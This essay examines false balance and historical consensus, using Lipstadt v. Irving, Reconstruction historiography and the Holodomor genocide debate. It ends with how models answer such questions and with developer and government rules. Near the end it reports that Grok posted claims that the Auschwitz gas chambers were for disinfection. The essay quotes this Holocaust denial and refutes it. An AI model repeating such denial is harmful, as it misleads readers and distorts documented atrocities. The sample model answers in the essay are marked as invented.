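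Balance also gives people a reason to manufacture disagreement. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a draft plan by industry groups, leaked in 1998, to recruit sympathetic scientists and train them in public relations. The planners meant to measure success partly by counting news articles that raised doubts about climate science. Lifton (1995) exposed a similar arrangement in history in *Professional Ethics and the Denial of Armenian Genocide*. The Turkish government had funded a supposedly objective research institute in the United States, which employed a historian who helped the government discredit scholarship on the genocide.

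Editors cannot distinguish this kind of dissent from a real division among scholars by counting the people who disagree. According to an article carried by the History News Network, *The Boston Globe* avoided the word "genocide" for the Armenian case for 15 years, preferred "massacre" and routinely included Turkey's view. Readers could not have learned from this coverage how divided historians were.

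### Lipstadt, Irving and the objective historian

The American historian Deborah Lipstadt refused to take part in this kind of balance. In *Denying the Holocaust* (1993), she recalls turning down broadcasters who wanted her to debate Holocaust deniers, including one who asked whether viewers should hear the other side. She was willing to explain who the deniers were and how they worked, but she thought appearing beside them would suggest there were two scholarly positions.

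Refusing to debate could protect a mistake, but in this case a court examined the deniers' arguments in detail after one of them, David Irving, sued Lipstadt for libel. She had written that Irving, who wrote many books on Nazi Germany, distorted evidence to suit his politics. He sued in England, where, as the encyclopaedia entry *Irving V. Lipstadt* explains, the defendant in a libel case must prove that the statements were true. Her lawyers relied on expert witnesses and called no survivors, because they did not want to put the Holocaust on trial. In April 2000 the judge, Charles Gray, found in her favour.

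In the England and Wales High Court's *Irving v. Penguin Books Limited* (2000), Gray wrote that it was not his job to decide what had happened in the past. He asked instead whether Irving had treated the evidence as an objective historian would. The case note by Schneider, *Objective historian standard applied to determine libel in Irving v. Penguin Books*, therefore describes the case as a trial of historical methodology. On Schneider's reading of the judgment, objective historians:

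- treat sources with appropriate caution and consider the motives of the people involved
- don't dismiss contrary evidence without examining it properly
- apply the same scrutiny to every account, including those that support their own view
- don't mistranslate documents or mislead readers by leaving parts out
- make clear when they are speculating.

Gray examined nearly 20 alleged distortions, according to The Independent's *Racist. Anti-Semite. Holocaust denier. How history will judge David Irving*. One concerned an entry in the telephone log of Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, for 30 November 1941. The entry mentions a transport of Jews from Berlin, followed by the words "no liquidation". Irving had presented this as evidence that Hitler forbade killing Jews in general, although the entry referred to a single transport.

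Irving said that any distortions were honest errors. Gray did not believe him, partly because the errors all tended to exonerate Hitler, whereas honest mistakes should sometimes have made Hitler look worse. The Nation's *History and the Holocaust* reported that Gray concluded "no objective, fair-minded historian would have serious cause to doubt" the existence of gas chambers at Auschwitz.

Unlike a count of experts, Gray's standard would expose a dishonest majority as readily as a dishonest outsider. It is less useful for catching errors that honest historians share.

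### When the experts were wrong

Historians of the United States once shared such an error about Reconstruction, the period after the Civil War when the federal government readmitted the defeated Southern states and Black men there gained the vote. The standard account in the early twentieth century came from William Dunning of Columbia University and his students, known as the Dunning School. They held that vengeful Republicans in Congress had subjected the South to corrupt Northerners and to Black voters unfit to govern, until white Southerners regained control. This account helped justify taking the vote away from Black Southerners.

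The Dunning School was highly respected. Dunning became president of the American Historical Association in 1913, and his students used archives to write detailed studies of individual states. A teacher who consulted the leading experts at the time would have taught their account as settled.

Black scholars objected early. In 1909 W. E. B. Du Bois read a paper to the American Historical Association arguing that the Reconstruction governments had given the South public schools and more democratic government. John R. Lynch, a former congressman from Mississippi, published a defence of those governments in 1913. Most white historians paid little attention. Du Bois developed his argument in *Black Reconstruction in America* (1935), which the *American Historical Review* did not review. He had done little archival research, partly because he lacked money and partly because segregation restricted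 Black researchers. Much of his evidence came from published records and the Dunning School's own books.

More historians began to challenge the old account in the 1930s. By the end of the 1960s, most historians had abandoned it, and the civil rights movement had discredited its racial assumptions. Eric Foner's *Reconstruction* (1988), which put Black Southerners at the centre of the story, became the standard history.

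This is a serious problem for any rule that relies on experts, and Bertucio thinks the epistemic criterion shares it. Dearden defined reason as the knowledge and methods of checking that people have developed at a given time. If those methods are poor, people will mistake a reasonable view for an unreasonable one. Bertucio expects this to cause much more trouble for moral questions than for empirical ones. Judging by Reconstruction, history seems less safe than he expects, because beliefs about race affected which witnesses historians trusted. Congress published thirteen volumes of testimony about the Ku Klux Klan in 1872, much of it from Black victims, and the Dunning School later discounted a great deal of it.

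### Can we tell a good consensus from a bad one?

Some historical questions can still be called settled. Du Bois was right because of his evidence, and most people who reject a consensus do not have comparable evidence. In *Historiographic Revision and Revisionism* (2008), the philosopher Aviezer Tucker distinguishes normal revision of history from distortion by how people treat evidence. Historians may revise an account because they find new evidence or because their view of what is important changes. People who distort history put what Tucker calls therapeutic values first, such as relieving a nation of guilt, and keep their account whatever the evidence.

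The difference shows in how a writer handles an awkward fact. Du Bois admitted there was corruption in the Reconstruction governments and pointed out that there was plenty in the North at the same time, whereas Irving misrepresented the entry in Himmler's log. Tucker's distinction does not automatically favour the majority. The Dunning School's account suited white Americans who wanted the North and South to reconcile, and its treatment of Black witnesses is closer to distortion than anything in Du Bois.

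Tucker also explains in *Our Knowledge of the Past* (2004) when agreement among historians is good evidence. The group should be large, varied and free from coercion, because shared knowledge is then the most likely explanation for the agreement. The leading historians of Reconstruction in 1910 lacked this variety. Nearly all were white men, and the major universities did not hire Black scholars. Historians who accept the Holocaust come from many countries and disagree about politics and religion. They agree just as firmly in Britain and the United States, where Holocaust denial is legal, as in Germany and France, where it is punished, so coercion is unlikely to explain their agreement. Turkey has prosecuted writers for what they said about the killing of Armenians, so agreement among historians working there is weaker evidence.

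These tests would have given a reader in 1910 reason to trust the consensus on Reconstruction less and to present Du Bois's argument beside it, though the reader could not have used them to predict the later account. Hand's criterion leads to the same conclusion, since Du Bois supported his contrary view with evidence. Anders and Shudak's rule does so only if the person applying it counts Du Bois as an authoritative expert, which many people in 1910 did not. All of this assumes that the reader had come across his work, and someone who knew the subject only from the standard histories might never have heard of it.

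A deeper objection is that people can disagree about what counts as a good reason. Hand replies that conscientious people agree on most important questions. Bertucio doubts this, and cites abortion and torture as moral disputes where they do not. The joint study by Chinese and Japanese historians gives Hand some support on matters of fact, since the two teams agreed about the atrocities at Nanjing, but not about the death toll.

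### Judging claims instead of events

A single event, such as Nanjing, can raise both settled and open questions. Warnick and Smith, in *The Controversy over Controversies* (2014), object that defenders of the epistemic criterion overlook how many dimensions a controversy has. Applying the criterion to one claim at a time removes much of this difficulty.

| Claim about Reconstruction | Evidence | Accounts needed |
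|---|---|---|
| Black men voted and held office in the South | Ample official records | One |
| Some of the Southern governments were corrupt | The Dunning School and its critics both accept this | One |
| The corruption arose because Black people were unfit to govern | None, and white officials elsewhere were also corrupt | One, which rejects the claim |
| Reconstruction ended mainly because the North lost interest, and not because of Southern violence | Both mattered, and historians weigh them differently | Several |
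| Congress should have given land to the people freed from slavery | Depends on values as well as evidence | Several |

Judging the claims separately would also have helped a reader in 1910, who could have accepted the Dunning School's archival findings about corruption while questioning its explanation of them.

Boykoff and Boykoff also looked at 367 articles on what to do about global warming, found that 78.20% were balanced, and treated this as further evidence of bias. The blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008), on Inkstain, accepts that false balance was a problem but objects that the study confuses what the science shows with what people ought to do. By Hess's distinction, what people ought to do is a policy question and does call for several accounts. The 78% is therefore much weaker evidence of false balance than the 53% for the human contribution to warming.

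Gray worked this way too. As CMS Law-Now's *Irving trial* (2000) explains, Lipstadt and her publisher won even though they could not prove every allegation in the book. They did not try, for example, to prove that Irving had a self-portrait by Hitler over his desk. Gray also praised Irving's archival research as a military historian, which shows that a writer who is dishonest about some documents can still be a useful guide to others.

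Historians have long disagreed about some questions even in the history of the Holocaust, such as whether Hitler intended from the start to murder Europe's Jews or whether the policy developed in stages. Pace says teachers should not treat the scope of the Holocaust as open. That is right for the overall scale, but historians have revised some of the figures within it. In 1945 a Soviet commission reported that four million people had died at Auschwitz. Around 1990 Franciszek Piper, a historian at the museum there, put the number at about 1.1 million. Historians had never based the total of about six million Jewish deaths on the Soviet figure, though deniers use the revision to attack that total.

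Some claims need to be divided further. The United Nations defines genocide as acts committed "with intent to destroy" a group, so the label depends on what happened, what the perpetrators intended and how the definition applies. In the History News Network article, the Turkish side accepts that 600,000 Armenians may have died but denies any attempt to wipe out a people. The dispute over the word is therefore largely about intent, and citing a death toll does not address it.

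A writer also has to choose which claims to include, because an account can contain only true statements and still leave out a massacre.

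## What does a good answer from a model look like?

Someone who asks a model about an event usually wants a few sentences, not a list of which claims are settled and which are open. Those sentences can be hard to write, as the Soviet famine of 1932–33 in Ukraine shows. Ukrainians call it the Holodomor, which means killing by starvation, and people still argue fiercely about whether it was a genocide.

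### What is settled about the famine

At the end of the 1920s the Soviet government began forcing peasants onto collective farms. It took much of their grain to feed the towns and pay for imported machinery, and exiled many of those it classed as kulaks, supposedly the richer farmers. The harvests of 1931 and 1932 were poor, but officials kept taking grain by force. They blacklisted farms that missed their quotas, cutting them off from trade, and closed Ukraine's borders so that peasants could not leave to find bread (Gilley, 2017, reviewing Anne Applebaum's *Red Famine*). A decree of August 1932 made theft from a collective farm punishable by death. By early 1933 courts in Ukraine had convicted 54,600 people under it, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Holodomor Remembrance Day* (2026).

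Officials registered at most half of the deaths, so demographers must estimate the total. *Demography of a Man-Made Human Catastrophe* (Rudnytskyi, Levchuk and colleagues, 2015) estimates 3.9 million deaths in Ukraine beyond the number expected in normal years, plus 0.6 million lost births. Meslé and colleagues estimated 2.6 million deaths. *How much schizophrenia do famines cause?* attributes most of the gap to different estimates of how many people left Ukraine, and adopts 3.6 million as an openly arbitrary compromise. Wheatcroft (2018), in *The Turn Away from Economic Explanations for Soviet Famines*, prefers about 3.5 million. The historian Robert Conquest's figure was 5.1 million. Viktor Yushchenko, a former president of Ukraine, spoke of seven to ten million, a range that Wheatcroft considers hard to justify.

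Soviet policy was a major cause of these deaths, and even historians who reject the word "genocide" say so. One of them, Wheatcroft, calls Stalin's policy brutal and the cover-up criminal.

### What historians dispute

Gilley asks whether Ukrainian peasants died "because they were Ukrainians or because they were peasants". The distinction matters because the UN Genocide Convention protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups, but not social classes. Historians also disagree about whether Stalin wanted the peasants to die.

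*Stalin and the Soviet Famine of 1932-33* (Davies and Wheatcroft, 2006) found "no evidence, either direct or indirect" that Stalin wanted people to starve. Davies and Wheatcroft point out that the government cut the grain quota for Ukraine's peasants in stages, from 5.83 to 3.77 million tons. Between February and July 1933, the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, also issued at least 35 secret decisions to send small amounts of food to the countryside, mainly to Ukraine and the North Caucasus. In March 1933, Ukraine's party leader wrote to Stalin asking for grain, which would have been strange if Stalin was known to want starvation. Davies and Wheatcroft still hold Stalin more responsible for the famine than any other individual. He blamed the peasants for it and did not seek grain from abroad, partly because that would have exposed the failure of collectivisation.

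They were replying to Michael Ellman, who had argued that Stalin consciously used starvation against the peasants, though Ellman accepted that the intended deaths might have been a very small proportion of the total.

Conquest changed his position, or at least his wording. In *The Harvest of Sorrow* (1986), he wrote that Stalin could have released grain at any time. After Davies and Wheatcroft showed him documents on the grain shortage and the secret relief, he wrote to them in 2003 that Stalin had not purposely inflicted the famine. He argued that Stalin could have prevented it but put other Soviet interests first, "thus consciously abetting it". We know of the letter through Davies and Wheatcroft, who oppose the genocide label, but Conquest asked them to make his view public. It would be wrong to cite him now as saying either that Stalin planned the famine or that Stalin was not to blame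 for it.

The Ukrainian historian Stanislav Kulchytsky accepts that collectivisation caused famine across the Soviet Union. He thinks the famine became genocide in Ukraine in the winter of 1932–33, when officials confiscated all food, not only grain, from many villages and then stopped the villagers from leaving. He thinks Stalin attacked Ukrainians as citizens of a republic that might break away, and did not mean to kill every ethnic Ukrainian.

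Applebaum also thinks the famine began with farm policy and that Stalin then turned it against Ukraine. She considers it a genocide in the sense meant by Raphael Lemkin, the lawyer who coined the word, but thinks it is hard to fit into the later legal definition. Naimark (2018) goes further in *Applebaum, Fitzpatrick and the Genocide Question*. He concedes there is little unambiguous evidence of Stalin stating an intent to kill Ukrainian peasants, but argues that the acts themselves can show intent, as the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found in the Bosnian case. He points to the measures against Ukraine and the simultaneous attack on its intellectuals.

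However, the acts don't all support the same conclusion. Naimark includes rising grain quotas among the measures against Ukraine, but Davies and Wheatcroft's figures show repeated cuts, though even a reduced quota can be more than a starving village can deliver. The Russian historian Viktor Kondrashin has found blacklists and travel bans in parts of Russia too, and at least four Russian regions with death rates similar to Ukraine's. Gilley could not verify those figures, but Wheatcroft's district maps also show no sudden fall in mortality at the Ukrainian border. If the figures and maps are right, it is harder to argue that Stalin singled out Ukrainians.

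Naimark writes that most genocide scholars are comfortable calling this famine a genocide, while most historians of the Soviet Union avoid the word. The expert answer therefore depends on which group one asks.

### What governments assert

Ukraine's parliament recognised the famine as a genocide on 28 November 2006 (Ukrinform, *Пам’ять про Голодомор*, 2026). At a meeting of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in November 2025, the Delegation of Ukraine (2025) called it a deliberate act of terror meant to break the Ukrainian people and destroy the foundation of their statehood. The Delegation of the Russian Federation, in *On the issue of the “Holodomor” in Ukraine* (2025), replied that drought and harvest failure had caused a tragedy shared by many Soviet peoples, and accused Ukraine of falsifying history. An earlier Russian foreign ministry commentary, which the Ukrainian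 human rights group KHPG published, also rejected the word "genocide" but spoke more gently of "our common pain and common memory".

### Three answers to one question

Suppose that someone asks a model, "Was the famine a genocide?" The answers here, like the shorter texts further on, are invented.

> Yes. Stalin deliberately starved millions of Ukrainians to death in order to destroy them as a nation.

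This answer flattens the dispute because it presents one side's conclusion about intent as if it were as certain as the deaths. Answering "No, it was a tragic result of bad harvests and bad planning" would flatten it too.

> Opinions differ. Ukraine says the famine was a genocide, while Russia says drought caused it. Each country has its own historians, and we may never know the truth.

This is false balance because it treats policy and drought as equally well-supported explanations, although the evidence that Soviet policy was a major cause is overwhelming. It also presents a disagreement among scholars in many countries as a quarrel between two governments.

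A good answer could look like this, with numbers added for reference:

> (1) Historians disagree about that, but they agree that the famine killed millions of people and that Soviet policy was a major cause. (2) Most recent estimates put the deaths in Ukraine at about 3.5 to 4 million, and many more people died in Kazakhstan and Russia. (3) After two poor harvests, the government kept taking grain by force, stopped starving peasants from leaving, and hid the famine from the world. (4) In international law, genocide means acts intended to destroy all or part of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, so the dispute is mainly about what Stalin intended. (5) Stanislav Kulchytsky and Norman Naimark, among others, infer that intent from the harsh measures against Ukraine in the winter of 1932–33 and the attack on its cultural and political life. (6) R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft also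 blame Stalin, but found no evidence that he wanted peasants to starve, and note that his government lowered grain quotas and secretly sent some food. (7) Ukraine and about 30 other countries recognise the famine as a genocide, and Russia rejects the term. (8) New documents on why Stalin closed Ukraine's borders, or better comparisons with death rates in neighbouring parts of Russia, could strengthen or weaken the case that it was genocide.

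1. The reader learns immediately that the label is disputed and the famine is not. Both are plain facts, so neither needs attributing to anyone.
2. The death toll is also a fact, but an uncertain one, and "most recent estimates" leaves room for the 2.6 million. Yushchenko's figure is missing because demographers do not support it, and listing it as a rival estimate would be false balance. Kazakhstan belongs here because between a quarter and a third of Kazakhs died, which bears on whether Stalin singled out Ukrainians.
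3. The government is the subject of every verb. "Food became scarce" would be sanitisation. The poor harvests stay in because they are important evidence for one side. Wheatcroft criticises Applebaum for relying on official statistics that hide the shortage. He and Davies estimate a harvest of 55 to 60 million tons in 1932 and 70 to 77 million the year after.
4. Without the definition, a reader can't see why historians who agree about the deaths disagree about the word. "At least in part" matters too. Gilley points out that Applebaum wrongly took the United Nations definition to require an intent to kill the whole group.
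5. This is an interpretation, so the answer says whose it is and what they base it on. The word "infer" tells the reader that nobody has found an order from Stalin to destroy the Ukrainians.
6. The opposing view gets about the same space because it has serious evidence behind it. "Also blame Stalin" is essential, since a reader might otherwise confuse Davies and Wheatcroft with people who deny that Stalin was responsible.
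7. The governments come after the historians, because a vote in parliament is not evidence of what Stalin intended. "About 30" covers two different counts. The Ukrainian delegation gave 28 in 2025, while Euromaidan Press' *How many countries have recognized the Holodomor as genocide?* (2026) lists 32, more than half of which voted after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The war probably explains that timing better than any discovery in the archives.
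8. Evidence has shifted this argument before. The Russian historian Viktor Danilov once misread archive statistics and concluded that the state held 4.53 million tons of grain in July 1933, which made it look as if Stalin had let people starve beside full stores. The real figure was at most 2 million, less than two months' supply. Archives have also supplied crucial new sources since the mid-1990s, according to *The National and the Social in Stalin’s Political Famines* (2018).

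Some of this follows directly from historians' professional standards, which forbid leaving out contrary evidence and require writers to make clear when they are speculating. The rest is inferred from historical practice, as is the advice below on shorter and more difficult requests. The historians quoted in the answer were not advising chatbot developers, and their work doesn't show that eight sentences are better than five or that an answer should end by saying what might change it.

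### When the user wants something else

If the user asks for two sentences, the deaths, the role of the state and the exact point of disagreement must survive:

> Soviet policy was a major cause of a famine that killed about 3.5 to 4 million people in Ukraine in 1932–33. Historians disagree about whether Stalin intended to destroy Ukrainians as a group, which would make it a genocide.

A model can leave out the historians' names, their evidence and the governments. Naming no supporters of a view is better than naming only the least credible ones. The JC's *Jewniversity corner*, a short newspaper column, considers it debatable whether the famine was technically a genocide, "as some Ukrainian nationalists insist". Readers would not learn from this that many genocide scholars also consider it one.

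A museum label has room for slightly more, but its wording also depends on who is putting it up. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Statement by Prime Minister Carney on Holodomor Memorial Day* (2026) calls the famine "a genocide orchestrated by Stalin's Soviet regime". Nobody will mistake that for a survey of historians, because it is a government's statement for a day of mourning. A museum that has adopted the same position can also use the word in its own voice, and the model can tell the curator separately that historians disagree. If the model doesn't know the museum's position, it should attribute the word:

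> After poor harvests, Soviet officials seized grain and other food from Ukrainian villages in 1932–33 and barred starving people from leaving. About 3.5 to 4 million died. Ukraine recognises the famine as a genocide, but historians disagree about Stalin's intent.

The label can omit the legal definition and the names of historians. If it accompanies a photograph, it must still give the photographer, place and date, because people have often passed off photographs of the Russian famine of 1921–22 as pictures of this one. VOA, the American broadcaster, gave these details in its caption for a picture Alexander Wienerberger took in Kharkiv in 1932 or 1933.

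A speech for one side may leave out the other side's arguments, because its audience expects advocacy, but its facts must be true and it must not misrepresent anyone it quotes. Both speeches of November 2025 would need correcting. The Ukrainian delegation said that more than 3 million children born in 1932 and 1933 had starved to death. If that were true, the estimate by Rudnytskyi and colleagues would leave fewer than a million deaths for everybody else. The Russian delegation blamed "severe drought", which fits 1931, but Wheatcroft attributes the losses of 1932 to damp weather and a slow harvest. The delegation also cited Davies and Wheatcroft on Stalin's intentions without mentioning how much they blame him.

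A model could write a stronger speech for either side without these errors. The Ukrainian speech could rely on the closed borders and the confiscated food, and the Russian one on the secret relief and the death rates elsewhere. One line outside the speech is enough to tell the user that it is one-sided.

If a user insists there was no famine, or that it was only a crop failure, the model must keep saying that the famine happened and that the state had a part in it, however often the user repeats the claim. It can leave out the debate about the word "genocide" unless the user raises it. Some of the best evidence against denial comes from people who had no wish to make the Soviet Union look bad. The Politburo's secret decisions to send food would make no sense without a famine, and the Russian government now speaks of mass starvation.

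The reply should still grant what is true in a false claim. In 2022 Maria Zakharova, the spokeswoman for Russia's foreign ministry, said that the main reason for the famine was a large-scale crop failure, and that Western countries had made it worse by demanding payment in grain. VOA rated this false. The harvest really was poor, and the Soviet Union did use grain to pay for imports, but its own government decided to keep exporting 1.8 million tons in 1932–33. Conquest changed his view when he saw the documents, and a model should likewise change its answer if the user brings new evidence, but not if the user only repeats a claim.

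A user who accepts all this and only doubts the word "genocide" is not a denier. Gilley criticises Applebaum for implying that the only alternative to calling the famine a genocide is to deny it.

Finally, a user may write that her great-grandmother survived the famine near Poltava, remembered men taking the last food from the house, and always called it genocide. The user asks whether it was.

> I'm sorry. What your great-grandmother remembered happened in many villages, and the Soviet government bears much of the blame. Ukraine recognises the famine as a genocide. Historians disagree about whether Stalin meant to destroy Ukrainians as a group, and I can go through their reasons if you'd like.

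The model should still give her the facts and tell her that historians disagree, because a model that said "yes" to her and "historians disagree" to everyone else would be telling people what they want to hear. The statistics and the names can wait until she asks. Her family's story also deserves respect as evidence. Wheatcroft argues that survivors can best describe what a catastrophe felt like but don't necessarily explain its causes best. A survivor can describe very well what happened in her own house without knowing why Stalin allowed it. The model shouldn't assume that the family was ethnically Ukrainian, since ethnic Germans in Ukraine died in similar proportions.

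### Is this kind of answer evasive?

A user who wanted a yes or a no gets eight sentences that contain neither word. She probably asked because she can't weigh the evidence herself, and the answer leaves her to do part of that. It may also seem cold. *Holodomor Remembrance Day* (timebinder, 2026) reposts a ministry statement in which Ukraine's foreign minister called naming genocide "a matter of historical justice".

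Careful wording can mislead even an expert. In the epilogue to *Red Famine*, Applebaum explained why the famine fits Lemkin's idea of genocide but not, in her view, the legal one, and added that the choice of term "matters less, nowadays". Sheila Fitzpatrick, a leading historian of the Soviet Union, thought Applebaum was rejecting the genocide argument and praised her for it. According to *Soviet Famines* (2018), Applebaum replied that this was "exactly the opposite of what I wrote". Many Ukrainians had worried about the same thing on social media.

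Length is the easiest of these problems to fix, because the two-sentence version keeps the essentials. Fitzpatrick's mistake supports using plain wording more than it supports giving a one-word verdict. Applebaum had a view but left readers to work it out. The good answer states in its first sentence what historians agree on and what they don't, and it leaves the user to decide only the questions historians haven't settled.

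If she still wants a verdict, the model can tell her that it depends on what counts as proof of intent. If a pattern of acts is enough, as Naimark argues, there is a serious case that Stalin committed genocide. If proof requires evidence that he set out to kill Ukrainians, nobody has produced that evidence. Getty's *New Sources and Old Narratives* (2018) also treats intent as the central question.

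A harder objection is that Stalin's government was secretive, so demanding documents rewards it for hiding them. Davies and Wheatcroft partly answer this. When Stalin had thousands of Polish prisoners murdered at Katyn in 1940, the Politburo recorded the proposal he endorsed, and historians have since read it. They have found nothing comparable for the famine, although they have read many of the Politburo's secret decisions about it. That is some evidence against a plan to starve people, but it is weaker than it looks, because starving a village, unlike shooting prisoners, may require only a refusal to send food rather than an order.

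## What do developers and governments ask of models?

The companies that build models set rules for how the models should answer questions like the one about the famine, and governments add their own demands through purchasing conditions and criminal law. Most of the companies' rules are about present-day politics, so applying them to history takes some interpretation.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. On factual questions, OpenAI tells them to rely on evidence from reliable sources. On moral questions, they should usually describe the main positions without choosing one, but they should say clearly that genocide and slavery are wrong. When a subject has several perspectives, they should give the strongest arguments for each and divide attention among the perspectives according to "their level of acceptance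 and evidential support". OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists.

The most widely accepted account may not be the one best supported by the evidence. In 1910 most leading historians accepted the Dunning School's account of Reconstruction, although Du Bois had the better argument. OpenAI also doesn't specify whose acceptance counts. If public opinion counts, a government can get a false account more space in the answer by teaching it for decades.

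In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for the story of Tiananmen Square. OpenAI says the model should describe the protests and massacre of 1989 and mention that China censors the subject. One of its examples of a bad answer is a refusal, which it considers an implicit endorsement of "the status quo narrative". Another is a pleasant description of the square's monuments and parades that never mentions 1989.

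Users can also ask for one side of an argument. If someone asks for the case that Stalin was a good leader, the model should write it, citing points such as industrialisation, while noting that his regime was responsible for millions of deaths.

However, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that objectivity is only a default, which an explicit instruction can override. An app's developer can give that instruction, and users may never see it. A ministry of education could therefore build a history tutor on an OpenAI model and tell it to defend the government's account, although OpenAI's usage policies forbid some kinds of deception. OpenAI promises not to compromise objectivity in ChatGPT through its own system messages, the instructions a company places before a conversation.

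According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI updated the document in August 2026 to clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for history because people often put a disputed claim inside a question, as in "Why did Ukraine invent the famine?"

### What the companies' bias tests measure

In OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company tested its models on about 500 questions. It took 100 topics from American party platforms and cultural debates, and wrote five questions on each, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. An LLM judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, with lower scores meaning less bias. It looked for five things:

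- dismissing the user's viewpoint, beyond disagreeing about facts
- amplifying the user's political slant
- expressing political opinions as the model's own
- favouring one side where several legitimate views exist
- refusing to answer without a valid reason.

Among the older models, o3 had a bias score of 0.138 and GPT-4o had one of 0.107. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral questions produced little bias, while emotionally charged ones produced moderate bias, especially when they were liberal. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed signs of political bias, but acknowledged that this partly reflects how rarely people ask politically slanted questions. The detailed results cover only American English and exclude web search.

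None of the five measures would detect false balance. A model that presented Holocaust denial as one of two respectable views would not be dismissing the user, giving its own opinion or refusing to answer. The fourth measure depends on which views the judge considers legitimate, and that is often what people disagree about.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, tests whether a model treats opposite requests alike. Its test, published in November 2025, has 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same task from opposing political sides, such as one essay in favour of the Democrats' health policy and another in favour of the Republicans'. An LLM judge then compares the two answers. Roytburg (2025), in *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating*, reported these results:

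| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 66% |

Anthropic designed the test and used one of its own models as the judge, so the small differences between the top scores mean little. The bigger problem for history is that the test detects favouritism but not errors. A model could write two equally good essays, one arguing that the mass killing of Armenians happened and the other that it did not, and get full marks.

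Anthropic's instructions for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, raise a similar difficulty. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) reproduces them. When a user asks for an argument, Claude should give the best case that the position's defenders would make, whether the position is political or empirical. It should decline only very extreme requests, such as those advocating violence against political targets. It should end with opposing perspectives or empirical disputes, even when it agrees with the position.

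This is a sensible safeguard when someone requests a speech denying the Soviet famine, because the speech then comes with the evidence against it. But if someone asks for the case that the famine happened, a model that applies the safeguard literally might add the deniers' arguments, when it could end with the dispute over the death toll instead. Anthropic reduces this risk in its January 2026 constitution for Claude by ruling out false balance and asking Claude to speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

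The other large American developers have published less detailed commitments. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app call for several points of view on contentious subjects unless the user asks for a particular one. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the model refused fewer than 2% of prompts on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for an earlier model. Meta presented this as progress against bias, but Llama 4 came last in Anthropic's test, so a model can refuse less often without treating both sides alike.

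xAI, Elon Musk's company, publishes the system prompts for its model Grok. In July 2025 one of them told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the line within days, after Grok had posted praise of Hitler.

### American purchasing rules

That same month, President Trump signed the White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order on the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to "prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be neutral and nonpartisan, and not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order doesn't apply to models sold to the public, and Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from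 federal dollars* (2025) quotes a passage from it saying the government should be hesitant to regulate those.

The order's main historical example is a major model that changed the race or sex of popes, the American Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for images of them. These were plain errors, and a model can avoid them without taking a position on anything historians dispute.

The order is harder to apply to written history, because it lists systemic racism among the concepts it associates with DEI. Suppose an official asks why Black American families owned so few homes in 1950. An accurate answer has to mention that federal housing agencies treated Black neighbourhoods as bad risks, and many historians would call this systemic racism. The order doesn't make clear whether a model that used their term would be giving an accurate answer or promoting a dogma. The Congressional Black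 Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) predicts that federal tools may leave out such subjects unless users ask for them, which would limit how the tools represent Black history.

The Office of Management and Budget followed with guidance in December 2025. Agencies must write the order's principles into their contracts, obtain documentation from the seller and give users a way to report bad answers. The guidance doesn't explain how an agency should decide which account of an event is historically accurate. Critics say the administration took down panels on slavery in Philadelphia, which suggests it is not a disinterested judge of historical accuracy.

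### Chinese rules

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to models offered to the public. They require providers to make generated content more accurate and reliable. The content must also uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion or damage the country's image.

A technical standard from 2024, which a national standard has since replaced, turned these demands into tests. Developers had to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse, and the model had to refuse at least 95% of them. They also had to prepare at least 500 questions that the model should answer, on subjects including Chinese history and the country's heroes and martyrs, and it could refuse no more than 5% of those. To pass, a developer therefore needed a model that would discuss history acceptably rather than avoid it altogether.

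In China, what is acceptable depends partly on the Communist Party's campaign against "historical nihilism", its term for accounts of the past that undermine the official history of the Party and its heroes. Since 2021, defaming heroes and martyrs has been punishable by up to three years in prison. One of the first people convicted was Qiu Ziming, a blogger sentenced to eight months for questioning the official number of Chinese soldiers killed in a border clash with India. Death tolls are among the figures historians revise most often, so a law that punishes people for doubting one restricts ordinary research as well as insults.

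### European denial laws and the Grok case

Several European countries punish Holocaust denial. German law allows up to five years in prison for denying or playing down Nazi crimes in a way that could disturb the public peace. A French law of 1990 makes it an offence to publicly dispute the crimes against humanity that the Nuremberg tribunal dealt with. France later extended the offence to some other crimes on which courts had ruled, but the extension doesn't cover the Armenian genocide. In 2012 France's Constitutional Council struck down a separate law that would have made it a crime to deny genocides recognised by French law.

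On 17 November 2025, Grok posted in French on X, Elon Musk's social network, that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were "designed for disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus" and not for mass executions. Within two days, the post had drawn a million views, according to *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'*. Scottish Legal News' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot investigated for Holocaust denial* reports that Grok had appeared to confirm the claims of a French neo-Nazi convicted of Holocaust denial, and that Musk had encouraged people to use Grok to check facts.

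The claim misuses the fact that the camp used Zyklon B, a pesticide, to kill lice that spread typhus. The SS also used it to murder people in the gas chambers. An answer that mentions only the first use misleads readers more effectively than an invented one would, because anyone who checks will find that part confirmed.

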